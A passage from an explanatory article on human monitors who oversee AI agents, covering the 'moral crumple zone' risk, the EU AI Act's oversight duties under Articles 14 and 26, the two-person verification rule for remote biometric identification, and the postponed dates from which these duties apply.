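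The opposite danger is that a monitor takes the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface*, the legal scholar Johann Laux calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. A company that gives one person 80 agents and then blames that person for a late decision would be using its monitor this way.

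### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that covers uses such as assessing job applicants. Many office and coding agents fall outside this category. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit each system's risks, autonomy and setting.

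As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it, so that it comes to "a halt in a safe state"

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and could use them to check a monitor's past decisions.

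Neither article requires a dedicated monitor. Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own staff and resources, so a user with other work can be the overseer if they meet the conditions. The articles also don't limit how many agents one person may monitor or how long someone may watch. A company might still need a dedicated person if its users have no time to oversee the system properly.

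The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people's faces from a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. Separate verification should help prevent one person from copying the other's answer. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the two people may include the person operating or using the system, so the law does not require someone whose only job is to watch.

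These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

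Before the postponement, when Laux discussed the rules, there were still no technical standards for meeting them. Laux warned against treating oversight as a checklist. An employer could hand an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then record that it had given instructions. To find out whether the instructions worked, it would have to test what the overseer did afterwards. Laux acknowledged that such tests are slow and costly, but a company that already plants errors to set its monitors' workload would have some of the results.
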